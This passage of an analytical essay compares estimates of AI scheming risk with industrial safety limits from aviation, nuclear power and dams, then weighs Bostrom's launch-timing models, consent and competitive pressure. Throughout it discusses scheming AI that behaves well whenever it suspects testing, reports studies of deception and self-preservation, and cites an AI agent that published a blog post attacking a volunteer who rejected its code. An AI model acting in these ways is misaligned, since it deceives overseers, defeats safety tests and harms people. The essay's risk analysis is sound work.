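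Accumulating enough test hours may be easier for AI than for aircraft, because a developer can run many copies at once. A million copies running for 1,000 hours would provide a billion hours of testing. But Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes that a program is equally likely to fail on every input, and a schemer would behave well whenever it suspected a test. A billion hours of testing without a failure would therefore show little about how it would behave when it thought nobody was watching.

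Other specialists are slightly more optimistic about conventional software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. Butler and Finelli disliked both of the options they saw for life-critical software, which were to accept a less demanding requirement or to stop trying to prove the figure by experiment.

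An AI developer could therefore ask why its software should have to meet a number that aviation cannot demonstrate for its own. One answer is that engineers can check a flight-control program's code against a specification. General-purpose AI systems have no such specification, and their developers did not write their behaviour line by line.

### Accidents against estimates

Calculated risks for nuclear power can be checked against its accident record. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a page by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts three significant accidents in more than 18,500 reactor-years of operation: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one accident per 6,200 reactor-years. Fukushima involved three reactors, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives one per 3,700. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the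 safety of nuclear reactors?* reports that estimates from the early 2000s put core damage at one in 20,000 to one in 50,000 per reactor-year. The observed rate is 3 to 8 times higher than those estimates if one counts accidents, and 5 to 14 times higher if one counts reactors.

If those estimates had been right for every reactor throughout the period, the expected number of accidents would have been between 0.4 and 0.9, and the chance of three or more between 0.6 and 7 percent. That is strong evidence against the lower estimate as a description of the whole history, and weaker evidence against the higher one.

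Defenders of the estimates say they shouldn't be compared with the whole history of accidents. Siu and colleagues point out that pooling all the accidents treats reactors as interchangeable, although risk depends heavily on a plant's design and operation, and operators have made major improvements since the early accidents. According to Visualizing Energy, the frequency of core damage in American reactors fell by a factor of five between 1992 and 2005. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues studied near misses, which are much more common than accidents and so provide more data. They found major improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent core-damage frequency, mainly for Western second-generation reactors, similar to the calculated values. They still thought such calculations had defects when used to state a plant's overall risk.

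The near misses are the best evidence for the modern estimates. The argument that plants are not interchangeable is harder to assess, because it can be used to explain away almost any accident. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* describes the usual reaction in other countries after an accident: "we don't build our reactors that way" or don't operate them that way. This may be true each time, but an industry that always responds this way cannot learn from the accident record that its estimates are too low.

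Assessments also leave out whatever nobody thought of. The NRC's 1975 study treated fires only briefly. After a fire that year at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, analysts developed detailed fire models. A French study later found that the risk while a reactor is shut down or at low power could, in some conditions, be comparable to the risk at full power, and analysts added that too. The earlier totals had therefore been too low, and no one could have found the reasons by checking the arithmetic. Siu and colleagues accept that an assessment can reduce this kind of ignorance but never eliminate it.

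### Dams that failed and dams that might

In the summer of 1997, the Bureau of Reclamation had a student make a similar comparison for dams, between its engineers' risk estimates and the historical record. *Comparison of Failure Modes From Risk Assessment and Historical Data* (Tatalovich 1998) took the historical rates from an earlier study of dams in the western United States, which recorded 99 failures in about 297,000 dam-years. The table gives the estimated and historical rates per 100,000 dam-years.

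| How the dam fails | Historical rate | Engineers' average estimate | Estimate compared with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water flows over the top | 15.7 | 4.7 | 3 times lower |
| Foundation gives way | 1.9 | 134 | 71 times higher |
| Water wears a channel through the dam (piping) | 9.5 | 3.2 | 3 times lower |
| Part of the dam slides | 0.7 | 0.06 | 11 times lower |
| Structural failure | 3.5 | 9.7 | 3 times higher |
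| Spillway failure | 0.9 | 6.8 | 8 times higher |
| Earthquake | 0.7 | 18.5 | 27 times higher |

The engineers' estimates erred in both directions. For the two most common causes of failure, they were too low by a factor of three. Tatalovich also found that some assessments left out types of failure that had happened to similar dams. Among earth dams between 100 and 300 feet high built after 1960, the historical rate of structural failure was 6 in 10,000 a year, but none of the assessments he collected for that group included it.

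The study was small, with between 5 and 42 estimates behind each average, and Tatalovich reported that the figures came fairly close to the historical ones once he removed a few extreme values. The historical record is also an imperfect standard, because the rate for earthquakes corresponds to about two failures and a region can go a century without the earthquake that its dams should be able to survive. An engineer who estimates a higher rate than the record may therefore be right.

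Errors of this size matter less than they seem to for the comparison with AI. If the industrial estimates are ten times too low, the actual risk from reactors and dams is ten times closer to the AI figures, which would narrow a gap of several hundred times but not close it. The limits themselves would not change, because they set the level of safety regulators want, not the level plants achieve.

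### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even a flawless-looking assessment gives only the probability of an accident if its reasoning is sound. In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg write the full probability of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where A means that the argument is sound. Suppose that a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. Give the report a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it does. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the overall probability is 1,000 times higher than the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the likeliest explanation by far would be that the report was wrong.

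One in 1,000 is probably too low a chance of error. Ord and his colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals, which suggests that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals do not retract every flawed paper, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Ord and his colleagues also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

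The same reasoning applies to a regulator's one in a million. If there is a 1 percent chance that a reactor's safety analysis missed something important, and the annual risk in that case is one in 1,000, the overall risk is about 11 in a million a year, or about 11 times the calculated figure. A second argument that does not depend on the first would reduce the remaining doubt, which is one reason for engineers to want several independent barriers rather than one excellent calculation.

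Model error has much less effect on a large probability. Ord and his colleagues note that it might move an estimate from 10 percent to 10.001 percent. Scheming estimates deserve more doubt, because the arguments behind them are much less secure than a physical calculation. If Carlsmith's reasoning has an even chance of being worthless, and the right figure would then be 1 percent, the estimate falls from 25 to 13 percent. That nearly halves it, but the change is small compared with the factor of 1,000 in the other example. Carlsmith's figure may already include such doubts, since a credence is supposed to reflect the chance that one's own reasoning is mistaken. People who put the risk from scheming at one in a million have a harder task, because they have to be almost certain that their argument contains no mistake.

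### Who has to remove the ignorance

If an applicant told the NRC that a new reactor might have a 25 percent chance of a meltdown or almost none, and that nobody would know without more research, the NRC would tell the applicant to do the research and come back. So if an expert's 25 percent reflects ignorance, that ignorance counts against the AI developer. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a former ExxonMobil engineer writes that mature industries do not begin operations whose safety they cannot guarantee at the required level of confidence. MIRI opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, but the engineer's description of industrial practice does not depend on that position.

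The rule has been less strict than this in nuclear power. Before engineers could calculate the risk, American regulators licensed reactors by assuming severe accidents and requiring barriers against them. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that a system is a schemer and show that it still could not cause a catastrophe. This is easier to show for a system that people can monitor and shut down than for one more capable than the people monitoring it.

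Regulators need some positive reason to take a danger seriously before they put the burden of proof on the developer. If ignorance always counted against the applicant, hardly anyone could introduce a new technology, because inventors can never rule out every danger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* addresses the related worry that tiny probabilities of enormous harm could be used to prohibit almost anything, and replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny. Experts' credences are much better suited to showing that a danger is worth taking seriously than to the precise comparisons people often make with them. Whether the right figure is 5 or 25 percent hardly matters if the question is only whether a developer should have to produce evidence.

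### Applying the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the engineers' method for AI. Assessors start with what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They ask what harm each of these could enable and trace the steps from the system to the damage in society. They record their evidence and assumptions and assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

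They use bands about a factor of ten wide because they think precise probabilities would imply too much certainty. According to MIRI's engineer, people in industry who have to compare hundreds of risks also often round them to the nearest factor of ten. But a refinery's bands are usually based on years of failure records, while a band for an AI system is based largely on the assessor's judgment.

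Fault trees transfer badly to AI, partly because a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system might find a way to fail that no one had included in the diagram. They compare the task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Unlike a broken generator, a scheming AI might look for the branch of the fault tree that the engineers forgot. Wisakanto and colleagues' method makes an expert's reasoning easier to inspect and criticise step by step, which is a large part of what a fault tree is for, but its outputs are still credences rather than measured rates.

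Another approach is to grade the evidence without stating a probability. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and a system's ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently scored whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered all of it and would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" and stressed that this describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. Strategic deception had the most studies but was still rated only weakly plausible. The evidence on situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, leaned slightly against it.

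None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. The systems they tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues warn that their selection probably favoured striking positive results. They also think strong evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to collect responsibly. An engineer can run a pump until it breaks, but a researcher cannot release an AI system to see whether it would take over. Some of the decisive experiments are therefore too dangerous to run, which weakens the claim that the 25 percent reflects ignorance that research can remove. Uuk and colleagues conclude that weak evidence does not justify inaction, and recommend sustained investment in better evaluations.

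### Incidents as failure data

Nuclear regulators learn from near misses. An NRC programme examines incidents and worn or faulty equipment at American reactors and ranks them using risk models. Suppose the invented plant lost its grid connection and both generators, but the crew restored power in time. In the model, such an incident has a one-in-ten chance of ending in core damage, so it would rank as a very serious warning even though nobody was hurt.

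The nearest equivalent for scheming is *Scheming in the wild*, a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI and a problem and included a screenshot or a shared conversation. An AI model removed most of them as irrelevant, and a stronger one scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents that scored at least 5. Most scored 5, which meant clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, but with partial proof, minor consequences or doubts about credibility. None was catastrophic. The highest score, an 8, went to an AI agent that submitted code to a widely used software library and, when a volunteer rejected it, published a blog post attacking him.

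Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts about scheming rose 1.7-fold. The incidents show that behaviour previously seen in experiments also occurs in ordinary use, and they may help researchers decide where to look next. The scoring was also reasonably reliable. On a sample of 52 posts, the model agreed with the two experts' joint verdict slightly better than the experts agreed with each other.

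These data cannot supply a failure rate without the number of conversations and tasks behind the 698 incidents, which nobody knows. In the worked example, the rate came from dividing 20 failed starts by 1,000 attempts. Nobody knows what share of users post about odd behaviour either, or how much more people were using AI agents by March than in October. Some screenshots may be fakes, although the researchers told the model to mark down doubtful ones. Estimating how close a deleted file or a hostile blog post came to a catastrophe would also require an equivalent of the NRC's risk model, and none exists.

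These data also cannot identify scheming in the narrow sense, because a screenshot of a lie does not show whether the system had been pretending to be aligned since its training. The incidents that matter most are also the least likely to appear. MIRI's engineer distinguishes evident failures, like a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, like a flat spare discovered only when the driver needs it. A competent schemer would be a hidden failure until it acted, so a month without reported incidents could mean that no system was scheming or that nobody had caught one.

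## Do very large benefits justify a higher limit?

If a regulator refuses to license a reactor, a utility can generate the electricity some other way, so society loses only the reactor's advantage over the next best plant. Advanced AI might offer benefits that have no ready substitute, such as cures for most diseases and much longer lives. Someone who believes this can accept both the scheming estimates and the industrial limits but still deny that those limits should apply to AI, because a larger benefit might justify a larger risk.

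HSE accepts part of this argument. It weighs benefits in the tolerable region, but above the upper boundary it sets them aside except in extraordinary circumstances. Anyone who wants a higher limit for AI therefore has to show that superintelligence is an extraordinary circumstance, or reject the idea of an upper boundary.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed argument of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Critics have compared AI development to Russian roulette, where anyone can stay safe by not playing. Bostrom replies that nobody is safe at present. About 170,000 people die every day, and almost everyone now alive will die within several decades.

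He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering bypass surgery. She can expect to live several more months without the operation, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of dying during it but may give her many more years in better health. Her choice depends on how much she values those later years and on whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

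Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He says that future generations would need a separate analysis.

### The 97 percent threshold

Bostrom's simplest model, which he calls go/no-go, is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, so people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

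Let x be the probability of failure. A launch raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. The general formula allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life:

1. If a person's annual risk of death stays constant at m, her average remaining life is 1/m years. For 40 years, m₀ = 1/40 = 0.025. For 1,400 years, m₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.
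2. Multiplying each lifespan by a weight for the quality of life gives q₀/m₀ without a launch and q₁/m₁ after a successful one.
3. A launch is better if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀.
4. Rearranging gives x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

The formula gives a threshold of 97.1 percent if life after the launch is as good as life now, and 99.7 percent if it is ten times as good.

The figure of 1,400 years depends on a cure for ageing. Bostrom also considers a much smaller gain, from 40 years to 60. Then (1 − x) × 60 must exceed 40, so x must be below about 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, the threshold would be about 67 percent.

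Under this formula, even small gains in life expectancy can justify large risks. The middle guesses for a catastrophe from scheming came to 0.5 percent, which is five times HSE's upper boundary if spread over ten years. A gain of about ten weeks of life for the average person would offset that risk, and a gain of about four and a half years would offset a 10 percent risk. So the formula would conflict with the industrial limits even if the true gain were far less than 1,400 years. It is a pure case of the utility criterion, which HSE found inadequate on its own, because it counts only the average person's expected years of life.

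The threshold also depends on what failure means. Bostrom counts it as death, but notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised the possibility of a worse outcome, in which a small group controls AI and holds everyone else in inescapable servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as ordinary life is good, the threshold would fall from 97 percent to about 49 percent.

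Bostrom told another reader that the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, a launch at any risk up to 97 percent would raise life expectancy. He does not present 97 percent as a risk that people should accept. He added that the model ignores many important factors, including how the gains are distributed and that people may value an extra year less when they already have many.

### When waiting is an option

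A patient who could have safer surgery next year should compare surgery today with surgery next year, rather than with no surgery. In Bostrom's next model, people can therefore postpone the launch while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. During the delay, people keep dying at a rate of 2.5 percent a year.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk to 18 percent, a gain of two percentage points. But an average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had an 80 percent chance of success, a loss of about two percentage points. The gain and loss are almost equal, and an exact calculation puts the best delay at about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, a year of research removes five points and the loss is just over one point, so the best delay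 is longer, about nine years.

In general, launching at once is best if the risk is below

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

and otherwise it is best to wait until research has brought the risk down to p*. Here r is the rate of safety progress, converted to a continuous rate, and ρ is a discount rate, which reduces the value of a year of life the further away it is. With ρ at 3 percent, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The next table gives p* for several rates of progress. In the last column, life after the launch is twice as good as life now, which requires a slightly longer version of the formula.

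| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | No discounting | 3 percent discounting | 3 percent discounting, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 percent | 44 percent | 72 percent |
| 1 percent | 69 percent | 37 percent | 61 percent |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 15 percent | 25 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 3.2 percent | 5.3 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.7 percent |

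The 97 percent in the top row is therefore the threshold if safety research achieves nothing. If research halves the risk every year, the threshold is about 3 percent. Larger benefits would not change this result much. With a 3 percent discount rate and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately at a risk above 34 percent, because waiting would improve the chance of reaching that future.

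Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, which suggests that they value the later years of a very long life less than the next few. Including a typical estimate of this effect from health economics makes the best delays somewhat longer. With a 20 percent risk and 10 percent annual progress, for example, the best choice in the last column changes from launching at once to waiting about a year.

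His fullest models divide the wait into two phases, before and after developers have a system they could launch. He expects safety research to speed up in the second phase, because researchers can study the system and use it to help them, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems. In one scenario, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five more years and 2 percent a year after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 10 percent. If it starts at 50 percent, the best pause is just as long, and the launch then has a 26 percent chance of killing everyone.

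Very large benefits therefore lead to the advice to delay briefly, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Some of his scenarios also favour speeding up development to reach the productive phase of safety research sooner. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do harm.

The case for a short pause assumes that researchers would learn a lot from studying the system. They would learn much less from a scheming system, which would behave well whenever it thought they were watching. In one model, Bostrom adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails about four tests in five. The best policy in this model is to launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures. A competent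 schemer would pass nearly every test, so this policy would launch it early.

### Wealth and the value of extra consumption

Economists have studied a similar trade-off in which the benefit is higher consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considered a planner who maximises total welfare by choosing how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The planner would also accept a much larger total risk if AI reduced deaths from other causes.

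A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each decade of running the AI doubles everyone's income and has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that life at today's income is worth 6 units, and that the only income that counts is what people have when the planner switches the AI off.

- If every doubling adds 1 unit, the first decade is worth the risk, because 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, which is more than 6. So are the second and third. The fourth would add nothing, because 0.9 × 10 is exactly the 9 units that people already have. The planner stops after 30 years, having accepted a 27 percent chance of extinction.
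- If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the second decade fails the test, because 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, which is less than 7. The planner stops after ten years, having accepted 10 percent.
- If the first doubling adds only half a unit, 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85, and the planner never switches the AI on.

The acceptable risk can be 27 percent or zero, depending on a fact about human welfare that safety engineers cannot measure. An extra year of life adds a whole year's value, while extra money only makes existing years somewhat better. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan at today's income, life would be worth 12 units, and accepting a one-off risk of less than 50 percent to get there would raise the average. The argument for accepting a large risk is therefore much stronger for AI that cures ageing than for AI that only makes people rich.

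Earlier economic work reached different conclusions about whether growth is worth added risk. Hall and Jones (2007) observed that extra consumption loses value quickly as societies get richer while extra years of life do not, so richer societies spend a growing share of their income on health. By the same logic, Jones argued in 2016 that it can be best to restrain growth or redirect innovation towards safety. This suggests that the richest countries, where most AI development takes place, have the least to gain from taking a risk for growth. Aschenbrenner (2020), by contrast, suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", rich enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might then improve the long-run chance of survival by shortening this period, even if it raised near-term risk.

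Binder (2021) asked when to launch superintelligence if the danger of waiting is some other catastrophe. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of research improves the chance of survival by more than the background danger reduces it. Suppose the background danger is 0.1 percent a year, with the same 20 percent risk from AI and the same 10 percent annual progress as before. The best delay is then about 29 years, and the risk at launch is below 1 percent. For the average living person, the best delay was eight months. The difference arises entirely because individuals die at 2.5 percent a year, while humanity as a whole faces only the 0.1 percent background danger.

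### People who do not exist yet

The main weakness of the surgery analogy is that a failed operation kills one patient, while a failed launch would kill everyone and prevent any later generation from being born. Individuals will certainly die without treatment, but the human species may not.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this omission partly because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make the welfare of distant generations a serious subject. He thinks Bostrom's statement of scope works as a "deniability clause", because readers will come away believing that haste is wise and Bostrom can reply that he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström fears what would happen if policymakers took Bostrom's paper literally.

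Bostrom gave roughly that reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse after considering everything. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that it is reasonable to study a complicated question one component at a time. This is a good defence of the calculations, whose assumptions are stated, but a weaker defence of the paper's opening line, which compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery without qualification.

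One reader tested how much this omission matters by recalculating the timing model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 percent risk and 10 percent annual progress, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 more years, and the chance of extinction would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent. In every case the reader considered, the best launch date moved back by at least four years. So the advice to hurry holds only if people care almost nothing about future generations.

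Readers disagreed about whether that describes most people. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Another replied that governments plan decades ahead on climate change and far longer on nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their current citizens and leave large debts to later ones. The waste example is the most relevant to the comparison with industrial limits. As Kent noted, the British rules gave future people at least as much protection as people then alive, so a calculation that leaves out future people departs from a principle that nuclear regulators already apply.

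### Consent

The patient in the surgery analogy decides for herself, but a company or a government would make the decision on superintelligence for about 8 billion people, most of whom have never heard the odds. Starr found that people tolerate far larger risks when they choose them, which suggests that they care about having the choice, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

Häggström's central demand is informed consent. He accepts that requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He thinks an ordinary person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. An advocate of an early launch might answer that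 this person is confused about her own interests. Häggström calls that answer paternalism and rejects it when the launch carries a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, a risk at which some of Bostrom's models still recommend launching immediately.

Bostrom replied to a similar complaint about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. A surgeon, for example, can tell a patient her odds and leave the decision to her. Bostrom also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the practical question is how people can influence them.

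The reply is fair, but it means that the calculation cannot raise a limit by itself. HSE could leave Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits, but no existing body can weigh them for the whole world. A majority vote would not entirely remove the objection either, because the minority would also die if the launch failed. Supporters can point out that a majority vote to wait would also condemn to death some people who would have preferred the gamble.

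### Who gains from an early launch

People would have good reasons to vote differently. Suppose again that the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. For someone with about 10 years left to live, launching at once is best at any risk below 48 percent. For someone with about 60 years left, the threshold is 13 percent, so she would do better to wait four years. Bostrom accepts that these interests conflict, and that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable.

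He thinks fairness may favour an earlier date, because many ethical theories give extra weight to people who are badly off, and these people have less to lose and less time to wait. He suggests that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, because old people want their grandchildren to live and young people want their grandparents to live.

One view that favours a later date, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On this view, people over 70 would gain little from centuries more life, while the young would risk losing the ordinary lifespan they expect. Bostrom believes this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent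 health. The study shows that old people value their lives, but it didn't ask the patients whether they would risk everyone else's lives.

The calculation also assumes that everyone receives the benefits. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got the 1,400 years. Averaged over 8 billion people, their gain would be about 0.0005 years, or four and a half hours. Under Bostrom's formula, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to about one in 80,000. The true distribution would probably lie between these extremes, since medicines usually spread as they become cheaper, but the highest acceptable risk depends on the distribution as much as on the medicine. Bostrom mentions that citizens of leading countries and people who take part in a successful launch might gain more, but leaves such questions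 outside the paper.

Another reader noticed that the formula gives the same score to two different events. In one, everyone faces a 97 percent chance of extinction and a 3 percent chance of a 1,400-year life. In the other, someone kills 97 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 percent can have that life. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, but the reader argued that the first is worse because it probably leaves no one to carry on. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers match. He added that many people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies depend on moral considerations that the formula leaves out, so they also count against using it alone to set a limit.

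### Longer lives by other routes

A benefit can justify a risk only to the extent that the risk is needed to get it. If ordinary medicine would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 55, and superintelligence would raise it to 60, only the last five years count in favour of a launch. The threshold is then 1 − 55/60, or about 8 percent, compared with 33 percent if all 20 years are attributed to superintelligence.

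Several readers argued that Bostrom had neglected such alternatives, including better treatments for ageing, less general AI systems that help biologists, and cryonics (preserving bodies or brains in the hope that later medicine can revive them). He does model one case, in which deaths from other causes fall to the post-launch rate just as superintelligence becomes available. The best pause in the scenario described earlier then rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 years when the initial risk is 50 percent. With a lower discount rate, it is about 15 years. One critic complained that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. An estimate could change the advice substantially, because people who expected to live for centuries anyway would have time to wait for a much safer system.

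Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that progress against ageing has been slow and that very few people sign up for cryonics. He also thinks large reductions in mortality are unlikely to come quickly even with systems close to superintelligence, because new treatments need long clinical trials before they reach most of the world. This weakens the case for haste too. If trials, factories and hospitals limit how fast treatments spread, many old people would die before they could benefit from a successful launch, and the model's immediate drop to a 20-year-old's death rate is too optimistic.

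### What a benefit argument must show

Before a benefit can raise the limit for AI, its advocates have to establish more than its size:

- The benefit must be the extra gain over the best safer route, including slower medical progress and less capable AI.
- They must compare launching now with launching later, because a benefit that is still available after ten years of safety research justifies much less risk today.
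- The people who bear the risk must have a credible assurance of sharing the gain.
- A body that can legitimately speak for those people must have agreed to the trade.
- The calculation must count the loss of future generations, or its advocates must explain why they don't matter.

The estimate of the benefit also needs as much scrutiny as the estimate of the risk. Nobody has observed a 1,400-year human life or a superintelligent schemer, and both estimates rest on chains of argument. A developer who dismisses a 25 percent chance of scheming as speculation cannot then treat a cure for ageing as settled. Refusing AI may also carry serious dangers, which is a separate question, but claims about those dangers should meet the same standard of evidence.

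Industrial practice has one precedent for a higher limit, HSE's one in 1,000 a year for workers, who are paid and can leave. The middle guesses for scheming, at about one in 2,000 a year, would be below that limit but above the public's. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent in a decade is at least ten times above even the workers' limit. Centuries of healthy life may be worth far more than a wage, but people facing AI risk cannot resign from it, and a limit more than ten times higher than the workers' would have no counterpart in HSE's rules. The ALARP rule would still apply below the limit, so a developer would have to wait if a short delay made the system much safer, even if the benefit were large.

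## Should a developer be held to the limit if rivals will build anyway?

The industrial limits depend on an authority that can refuse every applicant. If the NRC turns down a reactor, no other American utility may build the same design nearby. Nobody has that power over every AI developer. A company can therefore accept the industrial limits and a high estimate of its own risk, and still argue that stopping would protect nobody because its rivals would carry on.

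### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk an action adds to what would exist without it. Industrial limits often concern added risk too. The NRC's health objectives cap the risk one nuclear plant adds to the other dangers its neighbours face, compared with the same neighbourhood without the plant. The competition argument instead compares a company's AI with a world in which rivals have built something similar anyway.

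An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a reckless company building advanced AI alone would create a 10 percent risk of human extinction. If a careful company joins the race and takes the lead, the risk falls to 8 percent. If both companies agree to wait until safety research has caught up, it falls to 1 percent.

The careful company can say that its marginal risk is minus 2 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that is 160 million fewer expected deaths. The reckless company can say that if it withdrew, another company would hire its engineers and buy its chips, so the risk would stay at 8 percent and its own marginal risk is zero. Both claims could be true. The two marginal risks add up to minus 2 points, yet the world faces a risk of 8 percent for which neither company accepts responsibility. Compared with the agreement to wait, their race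 adds 7 points of risk, or 560 million expected deaths.

An 8 percent risk spread over ten years is about 0.83 percent a year, or 83 times HSE's upper limit for risk to the public. The risk under the agreed delay would also exceed that limit, by a factor of ten.

The careful company's defence, that rivals will build anyway, depends on a small difference between two guesses. If the reckless company alone would create a 7 percent risk, the careful company adds one percentage point by joining the race. Published estimates of AI risk differ by far more than that, and the company making the estimate usually profits from a favourable answer. Its precautions must also work against scheming. If its tests cannot detect a scheming model, its lead over rivals may do little to reduce that risk.

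### How the argument entered company policy

Anthropic used to promise something close to an industrial limit, though without a number. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk "below acceptable levels". At least in its headline form, the promise did not mention what other companies were doing.

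Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protection, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

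Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. On sabotage by AI systems, the danger closest to scheming, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems will not sabotage its work in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic itself plans to publish an account of its systems' capabilities and tendencies, how it monitors them, and the overall level of risk. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation but does not guarantee it, partly because future systems may be able to detect and manipulate tests.

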